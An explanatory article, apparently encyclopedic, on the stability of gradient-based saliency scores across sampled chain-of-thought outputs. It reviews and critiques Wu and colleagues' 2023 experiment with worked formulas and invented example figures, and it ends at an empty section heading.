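# Stability of Saliency Explanations When Chain-of-Thought Outputs Vary

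## Background: sampled answers, chain-of-thought prompting and saliency scores

A saliency score estimates how strongly one token (a word or piece of a word) in a language model's input influenced a chosen token in its output. The score is computed from a gradient. Saliency scores are one kind of attribution, which is any assignment of influence scores to parts of an input. People use them to explain single outputs by colouring the words of a question to show which ones supposedly led to the answer.

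If someone asks a language model the same question many times with random sampling, the model may write different reasoning each time and reach several different answers, and the saliency scores may shift along with the text. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2023) reported in *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions* that the scores of question tokens shifted less when the prompt led the model to reason step by step. The value of this stability as evidence depends on where the text and the scores come from.

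### How a language model writes an answer

A model's vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens. Each has an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the token inside the model. Given a text, the model runs the embeddings through its layers and ends with one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, and a higher logit means a better chance of coming next. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

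$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the user chooses (at 1 it leaves the logits as they are). The decoding program then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the probability of the whole output is a product of single steps:

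$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The symbol $y_{<t}$ is everything the model has written before step $t$. Every written token is therefore both an output and an input. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, traces much of the confusion about attribution in language models to this double role.

Decoding methods differ in how they pick the token. Suppose the model has written "The answer is" and its logits are 2 for "yes", 1 for "no" and −1 for "heads", with everything else too low to matter. At temperature 1 the probabilities are 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so it writes "yes" every time. Random sampling draws a token according to the probabilities, and about one run in four comes out as "no", a run being one sampled output for a fixed prompt and question. A temperature of 0.5 sharpens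 the odds, and "no" drops to 12%; a temperature of 2 flattens them, and "no" climbs to 33%. Top-k sampling first throws away all but the $k$ most probable tokens. With $k=2$, "heads" is gone, and at temperature 1 the other two share the probability 73 to 27. (Wu and colleagues sampled with $k=10$.)

In theory, greedy decoding gives the same output on every run, but in practice it often doesn't. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can affect the sum, and a tiny difference can change which of two nearly equal logits is larger. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, the order usually changes on a server because other users' traffic affects how many requests the machine processes together.

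The flips are rare and happen only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model over 32,640 prediction steps, first on each text alone and then in batches of 32. The top token changed 62 times, always when the two largest logits were within 0.05 of each other. In a long answer, one flip can change everything that follows, because the model continues from a different text. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics, using greedy decoding under twelve combinations of hardware and batch size. In a common 16-bit number format, accuracy varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. In 32-bit arithmetic, the variation disappeared. Yuan and colleagues also warn that when answers are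 sampled, the spread between runs combines the model's own uncertainty with rounding error.

### Standard and chain-of-thought prompting

Coin-flip questions are a convenient test of step-by-step reasoning because the model has to track one fact. One example is "A coin is heads up. Dana flips the coin. Omar does not flip the coin. Is the coin still heads up?"

In standard prompting, a few solved questions of the same kind come before the new one, each with only its answer. Chain-of-thought prompting adds the reasoning before each answer in these examples. The model tends to follow the examples' style when it responds.

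| Prompting style | What the model might write | Generated prefix | Answer token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The answer is no. | "The answer is" | "no" |
| Chain-of-thought | Dana flipped the coin and Omar left it alone. That makes one flip, an odd number, so the coin now shows tails. The answer is no. | All the reasoning, then "The answer is" | "no" |

The generated prefix is the text the model writes before the answer token, which is the first token of its final answer. This prefix is a stock phrase under standard prompting, but with chain-of-thought prompting it can be several sentences long, or many thousands of tokens long in recent reasoning models.

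Wei, Wang and colleagues named the method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) and tested it on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic puzzles, including coin flips. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 16% to 47%. It also notes that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" helps on many problems, even without worked examples. At the time, the gains appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters, and smaller models wrote fluent reasoning that made no sense.

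Wei and colleagues also tested whether the gain in accuracy came from the content of the reasoning. They had the model write a row of dots instead, which gave it extra tokens to compute with but no meaningful text. Accuracy stayed about the same as with standard prompting, and it was no better when the model wrote the reasoning after the answer. The benefit therefore seems to require meaningful text before the answer, where the model takes it in as input. This is some evidence that the answer depends on the written reasoning, but it doesn't establish that the reasoning accurately describes how the model reached the answer. Wei and colleagues called the text a window on the model's behaviour and left open how to characterise the computation behind an answer.

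### Four saliency scores

The gradient of a logit with respect to an embedding gives the rate at which the logit changes as each coordinate of the embedding increases. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) describe two established ways to reduce this gradient to one number per token, and add a contrastive version of each.

Write $x_i$ for the embedding of token $i$ and $q(y\mid x)$ for the model's output score for token $y$, here its logit. The target $y_t$ is the token that the model wrote, and the foil $y_f$ is an alternative that it could have written. The two gradients are

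$$g(x_i)=\nabla_{x_i}\,q(y_t\mid x),\qquad g^*(x_i)=\nabla_{x_i}\big(q(y_t\mid x)-q(y_f\mid x)\big)$$

The plain gradient $g$ concerns why the model wrote "no". The contrastive gradient $g^*$ concerns why it wrote "no" and not "yes".

In this example, the token "flips" in Dana's question has the two-dimensional embedding $(2,-1)$, though real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates. The gradients at that token, which are invented, are $(0.5,\,0.8)$ for the "no" logit and $(-0.1,\,0.6)$ for the "yes" logit. Subtracting the "yes" gradient from the "no" gradient gives the contrastive gradient, $(0.6,\,0.2)$.

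| Saliency score | Formula | Value for "flips" |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient L1 norm | $\lVert g(x_i)\rVert_1$ | 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 |
| Gradient × input | $g(x_i)\cdot x_i$ | 0.5 · 2 + 0.8 · (−1) = 0.2 |
| Contrastive gradient L1 norm | $\lVert g^*(x_i)\rVert_1$ | 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Contrastive gradient × input | $g^*(x_i)\cdot x_i$ | 0.6 · 2 + 0.2 · (−1) = 1.0 |

The L1 norm adds up the absolute values of the coordinates. It measures how sensitive the logit is to the token but not the direction of the effect, so a token that pushed towards "no" and one that pushed against it can get the same score. Gradient × input keeps the sign. If the model were linear, a score of 0.2 for "flips" would mean that shrinking its embedding to zero lowers the "no" logit by exactly 0.2. Models aren't linear, and Yin and Neubig also define an erasure score that zeroes the embedding and measures the actual change.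 Erasure is slower because the model has to run again for every token.

Gradient × input gives "flips" a low score (0.2), while the contrastive version gives it a much higher one (1.0). The scores differ because the second coordinate moves the "no" and "yes" logits by similar amounts, 0.8 and 0.6. Subtracting one from the other cancels most of that effect and leaves the part that separates the two answers. Swapping the target and foil changes the sign of contrastive gradient × input, from 1.0 to −1.0, but leaves the contrastive norm at 0.8.

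Yin and Neubig illustrate the benefit with the sentence "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2, an early language model, continues with "barking". Plain gradient × input assigns most of the importance to "from", which explains why a verb in "-ing" follows but not why that verb is "barking". The contrastive scores highlight "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when it is "walking". Yin and Neubig then tested the scores on pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar and where the deciding word is known. For example, "teenagers" decides between "themselves" and "herself" after "Many teenagers were helping". The contrastive scores generally picked out the deciding word better than the plain ones, which did not always beat random numbers.

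To explain an answer, Wu and colleagues take the answer token as the target and score every token before it: the worked examples, the question and the generated prefix. For a coin flip, the foil is the opposite answer. When they differentiate with respect to a question token, they keep the generated prefix fixed. The score therefore covers the question's direct influence on the answer token, but not its indirect influence through the generated reasoning.

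The choice of which tokens can receive a score also affects which ones appear important. In Nguyen's example, a model translating "The dog is black" has produced "Le chien est" so far. If all tokens are eligible, the French words receive most of the attribution for "noir", because they predict the next word. If only the prompt is eligible and the French words are held fixed, "black" scores highest.

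Gradients also carry some rounding noise. Thinking Machines note that a language model's forward computation repeats exactly when the batch is the same. The backward computation, which yields gradients, is less reliably repeatable. FlashAttention, a popular routine for one part of it, becomes much slower when the order of additions is fixed. Recomputing a saliency score on identical text may therefore change its last digits, though this change is presumably small compared with the effect of sampling different text.

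Integrated gradients, another gradient-based attribution method, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x_0$, often all-zero embeddings, to the real input $x$, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

$$A_i=(x_i-x_{0,i})\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x_0+\alpha(x-x_0)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

If the output score $f$ is smooth enough along that line, the attributions add up to $f(x)-f(x_0)$, a property known as completeness.

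### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People who use it will make better decisions because the highlights look sensible only when the answer is correct, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

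Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement or human labels, because people can't see the computation. By that rule, an explanation that highlights the deciding word in a grammar exercise mainly shows plausibility, although the exercise does narrow down what a model could have used to get the grammar right. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies the computation, so someone who looks hard enough will always find an input where the explanation doesn't match it.

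Stability is how little the scores of the same input tokens change from run to run. It is attractive as evidence because measuring it takes no judgement about what a good explanation looks like. If "flips" scores close to 1.0 in every run while the reasoning around it keeps changing, the model may have used the word in the same way each time, and the score may reflect that. But a method that scored each token by its number of letters would give "flips" a 5 in every run, whatever the model did. Saliency scores are better grounded than letter counts because they are computed from the model's gradients, but when they stay the same while the output varies, they may still be stable for some reason other than reflecting the model's computation.

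## The 2023 experiment: twenty sampled answers to each question

Wu and colleagues presented their experiment as a poster at a workshop of the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning. They wanted to know why chain-of-thought prompting helps models. They cite earlier work in which models kept 80 to 90% of the gain in accuracy even when the reasoning steps were wrong, so treating those steps as an account of how the model reached its answer can mislead. They used gradients instead because they thought these might be more faithful.

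The researchers expected chain-of-thought prompting to increase the saliency scores of relevant tokens, the question tokens that people mark in advance as needed for the answer. They also expected these scores to vary less from run to run and when someone rewords the question. The scores turned out smaller, but they mostly did vary less.

### Models, questions and prompts

Most of the published results are for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues repeated the tests on GPT-Neo (2.7 billion) and GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion). All three models are far smaller than the roughly 100 billion parameters at which chain-of-thought reasoning had begun to raise accuracy. Wu and colleagues lacked the computing power for larger models, and they needed open ones because computing gradients requires access to a model's weights.

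The questions came from four sets:

| Question set | Task | Possible answers | Choice of questions for the repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Say whether a coin still shows the same side after two people flip it or leave it alone | Yes or no | Random |
| CommonsenseQA | Answer a multiple-choice question about everyday life | Five letters | Obvious to a person |
| GSM8K | Solve a school mathematics problem | Any number | Short, with few steps |
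| SST | Judge an excerpt from a film review | Positive or negative | Obvious to a person |

For the tests of score size and rewording, Wu and colleagues used 50 questions per set and greedy decoding, so each question had one output. For the repeated runs, they used five questions per set and drew 20 outputs for each by top-k sampling with $k=10$. Across all the question sets, two prompting styles and three models, that makes 2,400 outputs. They chose easy questions so that such small models would not misread the wording before reaching the reasoning.

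Each prompt began with eight worked examples, many of them from the original chain-of-thought paper. Both prompting styles used the same example questions. In the chain-of-thought version of a coin-flip example, the explanation included who had flipped the coin, the number of flips and whether that number was odd or even.

### From an output to a set of scores

Wu and colleagues computed the four saliency scores for each output and left out any question the model never answered. The answer token is only the first token of the answer, so two long numbers that begin alike could count as the same target.

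The contrastive scores for SST, like those for CoinFlip, used the opposite answer as the foil. A mathematics problem has no opposite answer. For GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, Wu and colleagues used the correct answer as the foil when the model was wrong, and computed no contrastive score when it was right. Their contrastive scores for mathematics therefore explain only mistakes, such as why the model wrote 30 when the answer was 300. If a model gets a question right in some of its 20 runs, those runs are missing from the contrastive plots.

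Wu and colleagues labelled the relevant tokens themselves. For every CoinFlip question they used the same seven: "tails", "heads", "up", "does", "not", "flip" and "flips". For GSM8K they mostly marked numbers and words for operations. In one problem, Tim has five trees and picks six lemons from each tree every year, and the task is to find how many lemons he gets in a decade. They labelled "decade", "5", "6", "trees" and the two pieces into which the model splits "lemons".

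Labelling the other two sets took more judgement. The same people labelled one SST review, "this is a movie full of grace and, ultimately, hope", differently in two tests. In the test of score size, the relevant tokens are "full", "grace" and "hope", while the list for the repeated runs also includes "ultimately". The list for another review mistakenly contains "forecast" where the review has "foremost". These discrepancies matter because the claim is specifically about relevant tokens.

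A relevant token can also occur more than once. In one coin-flip question, a coin starts heads up, Sara leaves it alone, and Tony flips it. The word "heads" appears at the start and again in the final query about whether the coin is still heads up. In such cases, Wu and colleagues plotted only the occurrence whose score had the largest magnitude.

This rule can hide movement. In an invented example, the first "heads" scores 0.9 and the last scores 0.2 in one run, and the two scores swap in the next. The plotted value is 0.9 both times, although the influence has moved from one end of the question to the other. The rule can also exaggerate movement when scores can be positive or negative. If the two occurrences score 0.50 and −0.49 in one run and 0.49 and −0.50 in the next, the scores have barely changed, but the plotted value jumps from 0.50 to −0.50.

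### Scores across the repeated runs

The plots show each relevant token's scores over the 20 runs, coloured by the answer the run gave. For GPT-J on GSM8K, the points lie much closer together with chain-of-thought prompting than with standard prompting for all four scores. This is the result Wu and colleagues put in the main part of their paper.

The results for the other sets are less clear. The table gives their own descriptions of the clusters with chain-of-thought prompting.

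| Model | CoinFlip | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Remarkably tight | None given | Much tighter than with standard prompting | None given |
| GPT-Neo | Remarkably tight | Remarkably tight | Tighter, though less distinctly than for GPT-J | None given |
| GPT-2 XL | Very tight | Quite tight | Noticeably tighter, with a few outliers | Very tight |

GSM8K is the only dataset for which the 2023 paper explicitly reports tighter clusters with chain-of-thought prompting than with standard prompting. For the other datasets, it either calls the clusters tight without comparing them or doesn't describe them. For the two smaller models, the pattern is usually clearest in the plain and contrastive L1 norms.

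Wu and colleagues explain why results on the other three sets are harder to interpret. CoinFlip and SST have two possible answers, and CommonsenseQA has five. Under standard prompting the model writes a stock phrase and then the answer, so 20 runs with two different answers produce only two different texts, and each token has at most two different scores. The scores may look stable only because the output can vary so little. Wu and colleagues therefore find it impressive that the CoinFlip clusters are tight with chain-of-thought prompting, where the texts differ much more. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show that the scores vary less than they do under standard prompting. GSM8K is the best of the four sets for comparing the two prompting styles because its answers can be any number.

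They also counted how many different outputs each question produced in its 20 runs. These are the counts for GPT-J, with the five questions of each set in order:

| Question set | Chain-of-thought prompting: distinct outputs | Standard prompting: distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | 10, 7, 11, 4, 13 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 16, 13, 15, 18, 18 | 5, 5, 6, 5, 5 |
| GSM8K | 17, 17, 9, 17, 18 | 10, 14, 9, 13, 16 |
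| SST | 15, 16, 20, 14, 14 | 3, 2, 2, 2, 2 |

A few counts are higher than the number of possible answers. The models sometimes wrote "B" where the examples had "(B)", and sometimes called a review "neutral", which wasn't one of the choices.

The chain-of-thought column gives the number of distinct combinations of reasoning and answer, while the column without reasoning gives only the number of distinct answers. If one chain-of-thought run multiplies Tim's trees by his lemons and then by ten years, and another starts with the years, they count as two distinct outputs even though both end in 300. A chain-of-thought count of 17 could therefore mean 17 different answers or one answer reached in 17 ways.

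Wu and colleagues remark that GPT-J's scores on GSM8K cluster more tightly with reasoning even though standard prompting produced fewer unique answers. The counts don't support the claim about unique answers, because they don't show whether the final answers varied more or less with reasoning. This matters because a different answer means a different target for the gradient. If reasoning led the model to the same number more often, that alone could have tightened the clusters.

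The plots are also the only evidence of how far the scores spread. They cover one selected question per set, or 480 of the 2,400 outputs. Wu and colleagues report no variances or significance tests, although they had the scores to compute them. They say the selected questions are representative, but readers have to trust them on this and judge the spread by eye.

For GSM8K, the clusters tighten in all three models. This is weaker evidence than three separate confirmations, because the models answered the same question with the same labels. The four scores aren't independent evidence either, because they all come from the same gradients. Chain-of-thought prompting seems to have narrowed the raw scores for that mathematics problem, but it is unclear how often it does so across questions, and by how much.

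### Smaller scores and reworded questions

With GPT-J, the relevant tokens' scores were smaller in magnitude under chain-of-thought prompting on every question set and for all four types of score, even on SST, where the model's accuracy went up. Wu and colleagues had expected the model to "focus" more on important words when it reasoned.

The researchers call this drop in the relevant tokens' saliency scores "dilution". A chain-of-thought prompt is longer because every worked example contains an explanation, and the model adds its own reasoning before it answers. They suggest that with more tokens before the answer, each one has a smaller share of the influence on it. The drop wasn't limited to relevant tokens. Across all the tokens in the question and the output, standard prompting produced more very large scores than chain-of-thought prompting did.

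The paper's one detailed illustration is a set of coloured score maps for an SST review. Under standard prompting, the highest scores are on the tokens just before the answer. With chain-of-thought prompting, all the scores are smaller and the earlier tokens score relatively higher. The word "positively", which the model generated in its explanation, stands out in the L1 norms. This fits the idea that the model draws its answer from the reasoning, though it is a single example.

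Smaller scores may lie closer together just because they are smaller, so dilution could explain the tight clusters. Dilution also complicates the rewording test, in which Wu and colleagues rewrote the CoinFlip and GSM8K questions by hand while keeping their meaning, then compared the relevant tokens' scores on the old and new versions. For example, they joined "Sara does not flip the coin. Tony flips the coin." into a single sentence with "but".

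For GPT-J on GSM8K, the scores changed drastically under standard prompting and stayed nearly constant under chain-of-thought prompting. Wu and colleagues take the far smaller range of scores in the chain-of-thought plot as further support. But the chain-of-thought scores are also smaller, so one would expect them to cover a smaller range even if rewording changed both sets of scores by the same percentage.

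The same pattern appeared for GPT-J on CoinFlip, for GPT-2 XL on both datasets and for GPT-Neo on GSM8K. The exception was GPT-Neo on CoinFlip, where Wu and colleagues say the trend "does not seem to quite hold". GPT-Neo's accuracy there also changed with rewording, falling from 35 correct answers out of 50 to 27 under standard prompting and rising from 29 to 36 with reasoning. Wu and colleagues reworded the worked examples too, so the test can't isolate the effect of rewording the question.

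### Stable scores and correct answers

Wu and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting leads models to consider question tokens "in a more stable manner", and that this may make their answers more consistently accurate. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) repeats both claims in its account of chain-of-thought research.

The claim about stability is based on the plots. The claim about accuracy is a hypothesis, and the paper's accuracy figures give it little support. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 50 on the original questions, first with standard prompting and then with chain-of-thought prompting.

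| Model | CommonsenseQA | SST | CoinFlip | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 16, then 19 | 25, then 32 | 37, then 37 | 1, then 2 |
| GPT-Neo | 13, then 11 | 25, then 34 | 35, then 29 | 0, then 1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 10, then 9 | 26, then 38 | 18, then 25 | 1, then 1 |

These results don't show a link between stability and accuracy. If more stable scores led to better answers, accuracy should have improved most where the scores became most stable. The clusters tightened most clearly on GSM8K, where the models still got nearly every question wrong. All three models improved on SST, but that is the one dataset where Wu and colleagues don't describe the clusters for GPT-J and GPT-Neo as tight. The comparison is rough because the accuracy figures come from greedy decoding on 50 questions, while each plot comes from 20 samples of one question.

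The GSM8K result is also limited because most of GPT-J's mathematics answers were wrong. The model solved one problem out of 50 without reasoning and two with it, though it may have done better in the repeated runs, which used some of the easier problems. If "decade" gets nearly the same score in 20 runs while the model keeps failing to multiply by ten, the stable score can't mean that the model used the word correctly. The score could still accurately describe a bad computation. Explanations of wrong answers are useful, but we can learn little from them about why reasoning helps when it does.

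The gains on SST are easier to believe because all three models improved. For GPT-J alone, a gain of seven reviews could be luck. Half of the reviews were positive and half negative, so a model that always wrote "positive" would get 25 right. *Reassessing the Role of Chain-of-Thought in Sentiment Analysis* (2025) found a smaller effect of reasoning in Gemma2-2b, another small model. It compared the similarity between input and output tokens under several prompts. The overall sentiment of the output was about as similar to the input text with reasoning as without, which suggests that reasoning may not have changed the model's interpretation much. Token similarity isn't a saliency score, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

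Wu and colleagues also read GPT-J's explanations by hand to see whether right answers came from right reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, 23 of 50 explanations contained the correct option, but in seven of those cases the model then gave the wrong letter. When asked behind what small door people keep canned goods, it gave the cupboard in its explanation, which was the correct option, D, but answered C. One of the worked examples in its prompt contains the same mistake: the explanation gives "natural habitat", option C, but the answer is B.

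Wu and colleagues checked the SST explanations leniently, counting one as correct if it picked out the right words, even if it misjudged their sentiment. For example, GPT-J labeled the phrase "visually bland" positive and then classified the review as positive, which counts as correct reasoning with an incorrect answer. By that standard, the reasoning was correct in 38 of 50 cases, and eight of those 38 ended in a wrong answer.

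These errors make it hard to know what a stable score for a question token would mean in such a model. When the explanation names the cupboard but the answer is C, the answer token doesn't follow from the reasoning, and the influence of "small" or "door" on the letter C has little to do with choosing a place for canned goods. Wu and colleagues consider it a strength that saliency scores don't depend on what the text means, since small models' explanations can be misleading or nonsensical. The scores can therefore be computed for any output, but they aren't evidence about reasoning when there was hardly any reasoning to explain.

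### Limits that the researchers set out, and newer models

Wu and colleagues call their method a first step. They propose repeating the tests on larger models, where chain-of-thought prompting works better, and on more questions and question sets. They would also like software or paid crowdworkers to pick the relevant tokens. Like earlier researchers, they found that different gradient methods gave significantly different values, and they suggest checking the results with other interpretability tools.

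Repeating the experiment no longer requires a very large model. Ferrao, Basar and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Counts?*, tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which is about as big as GPT-2 XL, on problems from GSM8K and their translations. In English, it solved 59.2% of the problems when given eight worked examples of reasoning and a required output format, but less than 10% when given only the question. The two conditions differ in more than the reasoning, but a model of this size can now do school mathematics by writing out steps, which GPT-J could not do.

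Ferrao and colleagues also computed gradient-based scores for this model, on eight problems per language, and found that later reasoning steps tended to influence the answer more than earlier ones. They call this part a case study because it is so small. They generated one output per question, so they didn't measure how much the scores vary from run to run. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) also studied the reasoning rather than the question. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, they estimated how much each part of a written chain of thought contributed to the parts after it in four reasoning models, without using gradients.

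## Two sources of variation: a different answer and different reasoning

Wu and colleagues asked a model the same question 20 times with the same worked examples, so only the text that the model wrote could change. For a saliency score, that text consists of the generated prefix $c$ and the answer token $a$, so the score of a question token such as "flips" is a function $S(c,a)$. A contrastive score also depends on the foil, but in this experiment the model's answer and the correct answer determine the foil.

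The model writes the prefix before the answer, and the prefix affects which answer follows. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) describes this dependence using the probability of each answer given the question and the reasoning so far.

Under standard prompting, the prefix is almost always "The answer is". Two runs that both answer "no" then have the same target and the same text before it, so "flips" must get the same score in both, apart from rounding error. With chain-of-thought prompting, two runs that both answer "no" may contain different reasoning, so the gradient passes through different text and the scores can differ.

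### Splitting the spread by answer

The variance of a set of scores is their average squared distance from the mean. The law of total variance, a standard identity in statistics, splits it into two parts. With $A$ for the answer that a run gives,

$$\operatorname{Var}(S)=\underbrace{E[\operatorname{Var}(S\mid A)]}_{\text{within-answer}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(E[S\mid A])}_{\text{between-answer}}$$

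Within-answer spread is the average variance among runs that give the same answer. Between-answer spread is the variance that would remain if every run had the mean score of its answer group. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of benchmark results in the same way, grouping them by question to separate differences between questions from differences between samples for the same question.

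The numbers in this table are invented, because Wu and colleagues did not split their scores this way. Each prompting style has ten runs with the answer "yes" and ten with the answer "no".

| Prompting style | Scores in "yes" runs | Scores in "no" runs | Within-answer | Between-answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6 in all ten | 2 in all ten | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Chain-of-thought | 1 in five, 2 in five | 0 in five, 1 in five | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

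Under standard prompting, the overall mean is 4 and every score is 2 away from it, which gives a variance of 4. With reasoning, the "yes" runs have a mean of 1.5 and the "no" runs a mean of 0.5. Each score is 0.5 away from its group's mean, and each group's mean is 0.5 away from the overall mean of 1. The variance within groups and the variance between groups are therefore both 0.25.

The total variance of the scores is one-eighth as large with reasoning as without it, entirely because the gap between "yes" runs and "no" runs is smaller. Among runs with the same answer, the scores vary more with reasoning.

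If the lead-in is always the same, the scores for a given answer don't vary under standard prompting on GSM8K's mathematics problems either, and all the spread under that method comes from the model giving different numbers. The tighter clusters with reasoning in the GSM8K plots then mean that changing the reasoning and the answer together moved the scores less than changing the answer alone did under standard prompting. They don't mean that "decade" had a steadier influence on any given answer, because under standard prompting its influence on a given answer couldn't vary at all.

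The lead-in sometimes varies. Even if the model writes each of the three words in "The answer is" with a probability of 99%, there is a 45% chance that at least one of 20 runs starts differently. Such a run would not show up in Wu and colleagues' counts for standard prompting, but it could be visible in their plots. Under standard prompting, points for the same token and the same answer should coincide, and any that don't probably come from runs with another lead-in.

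Grouping runs by answer also requires deciding which answers count as the same. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* uses a program that maps each written answer to one label. Such a program would sensibly group "B" with "(B)", but the opening bracket changes either the target token or the text before it. The group would then show some within-answer spread even under standard prompting.

### Questions with two possible answers

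CoinFlip and SST have two possible answers each, and the foil is always the other one. For a fixed prefix, let $g_{\text{no}}$ and $g_{\text{yes}}$ be the gradients of the two logits at the token "flips", whose embedding is $x$. The contrastive gradient is $g^*=g_{\text{no}}-g_{\text{yes}}$ in a run that answers "no". In a run that answers "yes", it is $g_{\text{yes}}-g_{\text{no}}=-g^*$. The contrastive scores of the "yes" run are therefore

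$$\lVert -g^*\rVert_1=\lVert g^*\rVert_1,\qquad (-g^*)\cdot x=-(g^*\cdot x)$$

The next table applies this to the invented coin-flip gradients from earlier, $(0.5,\,0.8)$ for "no" and $(-0.1,\,0.6)$ for "yes", with the embedding $(2,-1)$. Ten runs answer "yes" and ten answer "no", all after the same lead-in.

| Saliency score | Value in "no" runs | Value in "yes" runs | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
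| Gradient L1 norm | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| Gradient × input | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.25 |
| Contrastive gradient L1 norm | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1 |

The contrastive norm has zero variance under standard prompting, so chain-of-thought prompting can't make this score more stable. It makes the score less stable whenever different reasoning changes the size of the contrastive gradient.

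Contrastive gradient × input has the opposite problem, because it switches between $m$ and $-m$ whenever the answer changes. If the model answers "yes" in a share $p$ of the runs, the score's variance is $4p(1-p)m^2$, which is $m^2$ when the answers split evenly but only $0.36m^2$ when 18 of 20 runs give the same answer. If reasoning led the model to give the same answer more often, this score would look more stable even if the influence of "flips" had the same size in every run.

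*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) supports the algebra, though it doesn't deal with repeated sampling. It defines a contrastive attribution as the target's attribution minus the foil's, so exchanging the two reverses the sign. This holds exactly for gradient × input. For the norm, the result depends on whether the subtraction comes before or after taking the norm. The contrastive norm subtracts the gradients first and gives "flips" a score of 0.8 for either answer. Subtracting the two plain norms would give 0.6 for "no" and −0.6 for "yes", and the spread would no longer be zero.

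Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, made a related point about image classifiers. A two-class classifier can have one output or two, and they argue that the difference between the two logits plays the role of the single output. Explaining either logit alone leaves out half of the decision. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) later found that when two classes dominated an image's predictions, their contrastive heatmaps were almost complementary. They were presumably not fully complementary because the remaining classes still had a little probability.

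The tokens "yes" and "no" seem to be the real alternatives in a coin-flip question. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) found that they were the two most probable tokens at the answer step in Gemma2-2b, Gemma2-9b and LLaMA2-13b.

### What the CoinFlip and SST plots can show

Wu and colleagues' captions and counts help identify the plotted questions. The caption for GPT-J on CoinFlip mentions seven different chain-of-thought outputs, and only the second question, about Sara and Tony, has that count. The captions for GPT-Neo (10 outputs) and GPT-2 XL (14) match the same question. For SST, the caption for GPT-2 XL mentions 13 outputs, which matches both the second and third reviews.

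Under standard prompting, all three models gave exactly two different answers to each of these questions. The counts rule out "neutral" as a third answer for the plotted questions. If the lead-ins were also identical, each relevant token's 20 contrastive norms should lie at a single height under standard prompting, so their spread with reasoning can't be smaller. This is a stronger claim than the one in the captions, which say only that the spread under standard prompting "may potentially be smaller" than with reasoning.

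This undercuts one of the more striking results, the tight chain-of-thought clusters for GPT-Neo on CoinFlip. The clusters stand out most in the plain and contrastive L1 norms, but standard prompting should have no spread on the contrastive norm. They look less tight in contrastive gradient × input, which is also unsurprising because that score changes sign whenever the model changes its answer.

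The argument only partly applies when "neutral" occurs, as in some of the other SST runs. "Neutral" has no opposite, so the foil needs a separate rule, and the contrastive gradient is no longer just $g^*$ or $-g^*$.

### Repeated outputs

Runs with identical text have identical scores, so their points overlap in a plot. On the fourth CoinFlip question, GPT-J wrote only four different outputs in its 20 chain-of-thought runs, so each token can have at most four different scores. The other 16 runs give no more information about how the scores change when the reasoning differs. On the plotted question, 13 of the 20 runs are repeats.

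The repeats show how often the model writes each output, so it would be wrong simply to discard them. Suppose four outputs give "flips" the scores 1, 2, 3 and 6, and they occur 14, 3, 2 and 1 times. The variance is 1.44 over all 20 runs and 3.5 if each output counts once. The smaller number measures the variation someone would see by asking the question repeatedly. The larger one measures how much the score differs among the texts the model wrote. Both are useful, provided researchers also report the number of distinct outputs.

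Twenty runs can also miss outputs: one with a 5% probability will be absent about 36% of the time, and if its score is unusual, the scores will look less spread out than they are. *Thought Branches* (2025) argues that understanding a reasoning model requires studying the distribution of its possible chains of thought, and that averaging over a handful of random seeds is not enough to support causal claims. More runs would help with chain-of-thought prompting. Under standard prompting with a fixed lead-in, they would only improve the estimate of how often each answer occurs, because one run per answer already gives every score.

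### Separating the answer from the reasoning

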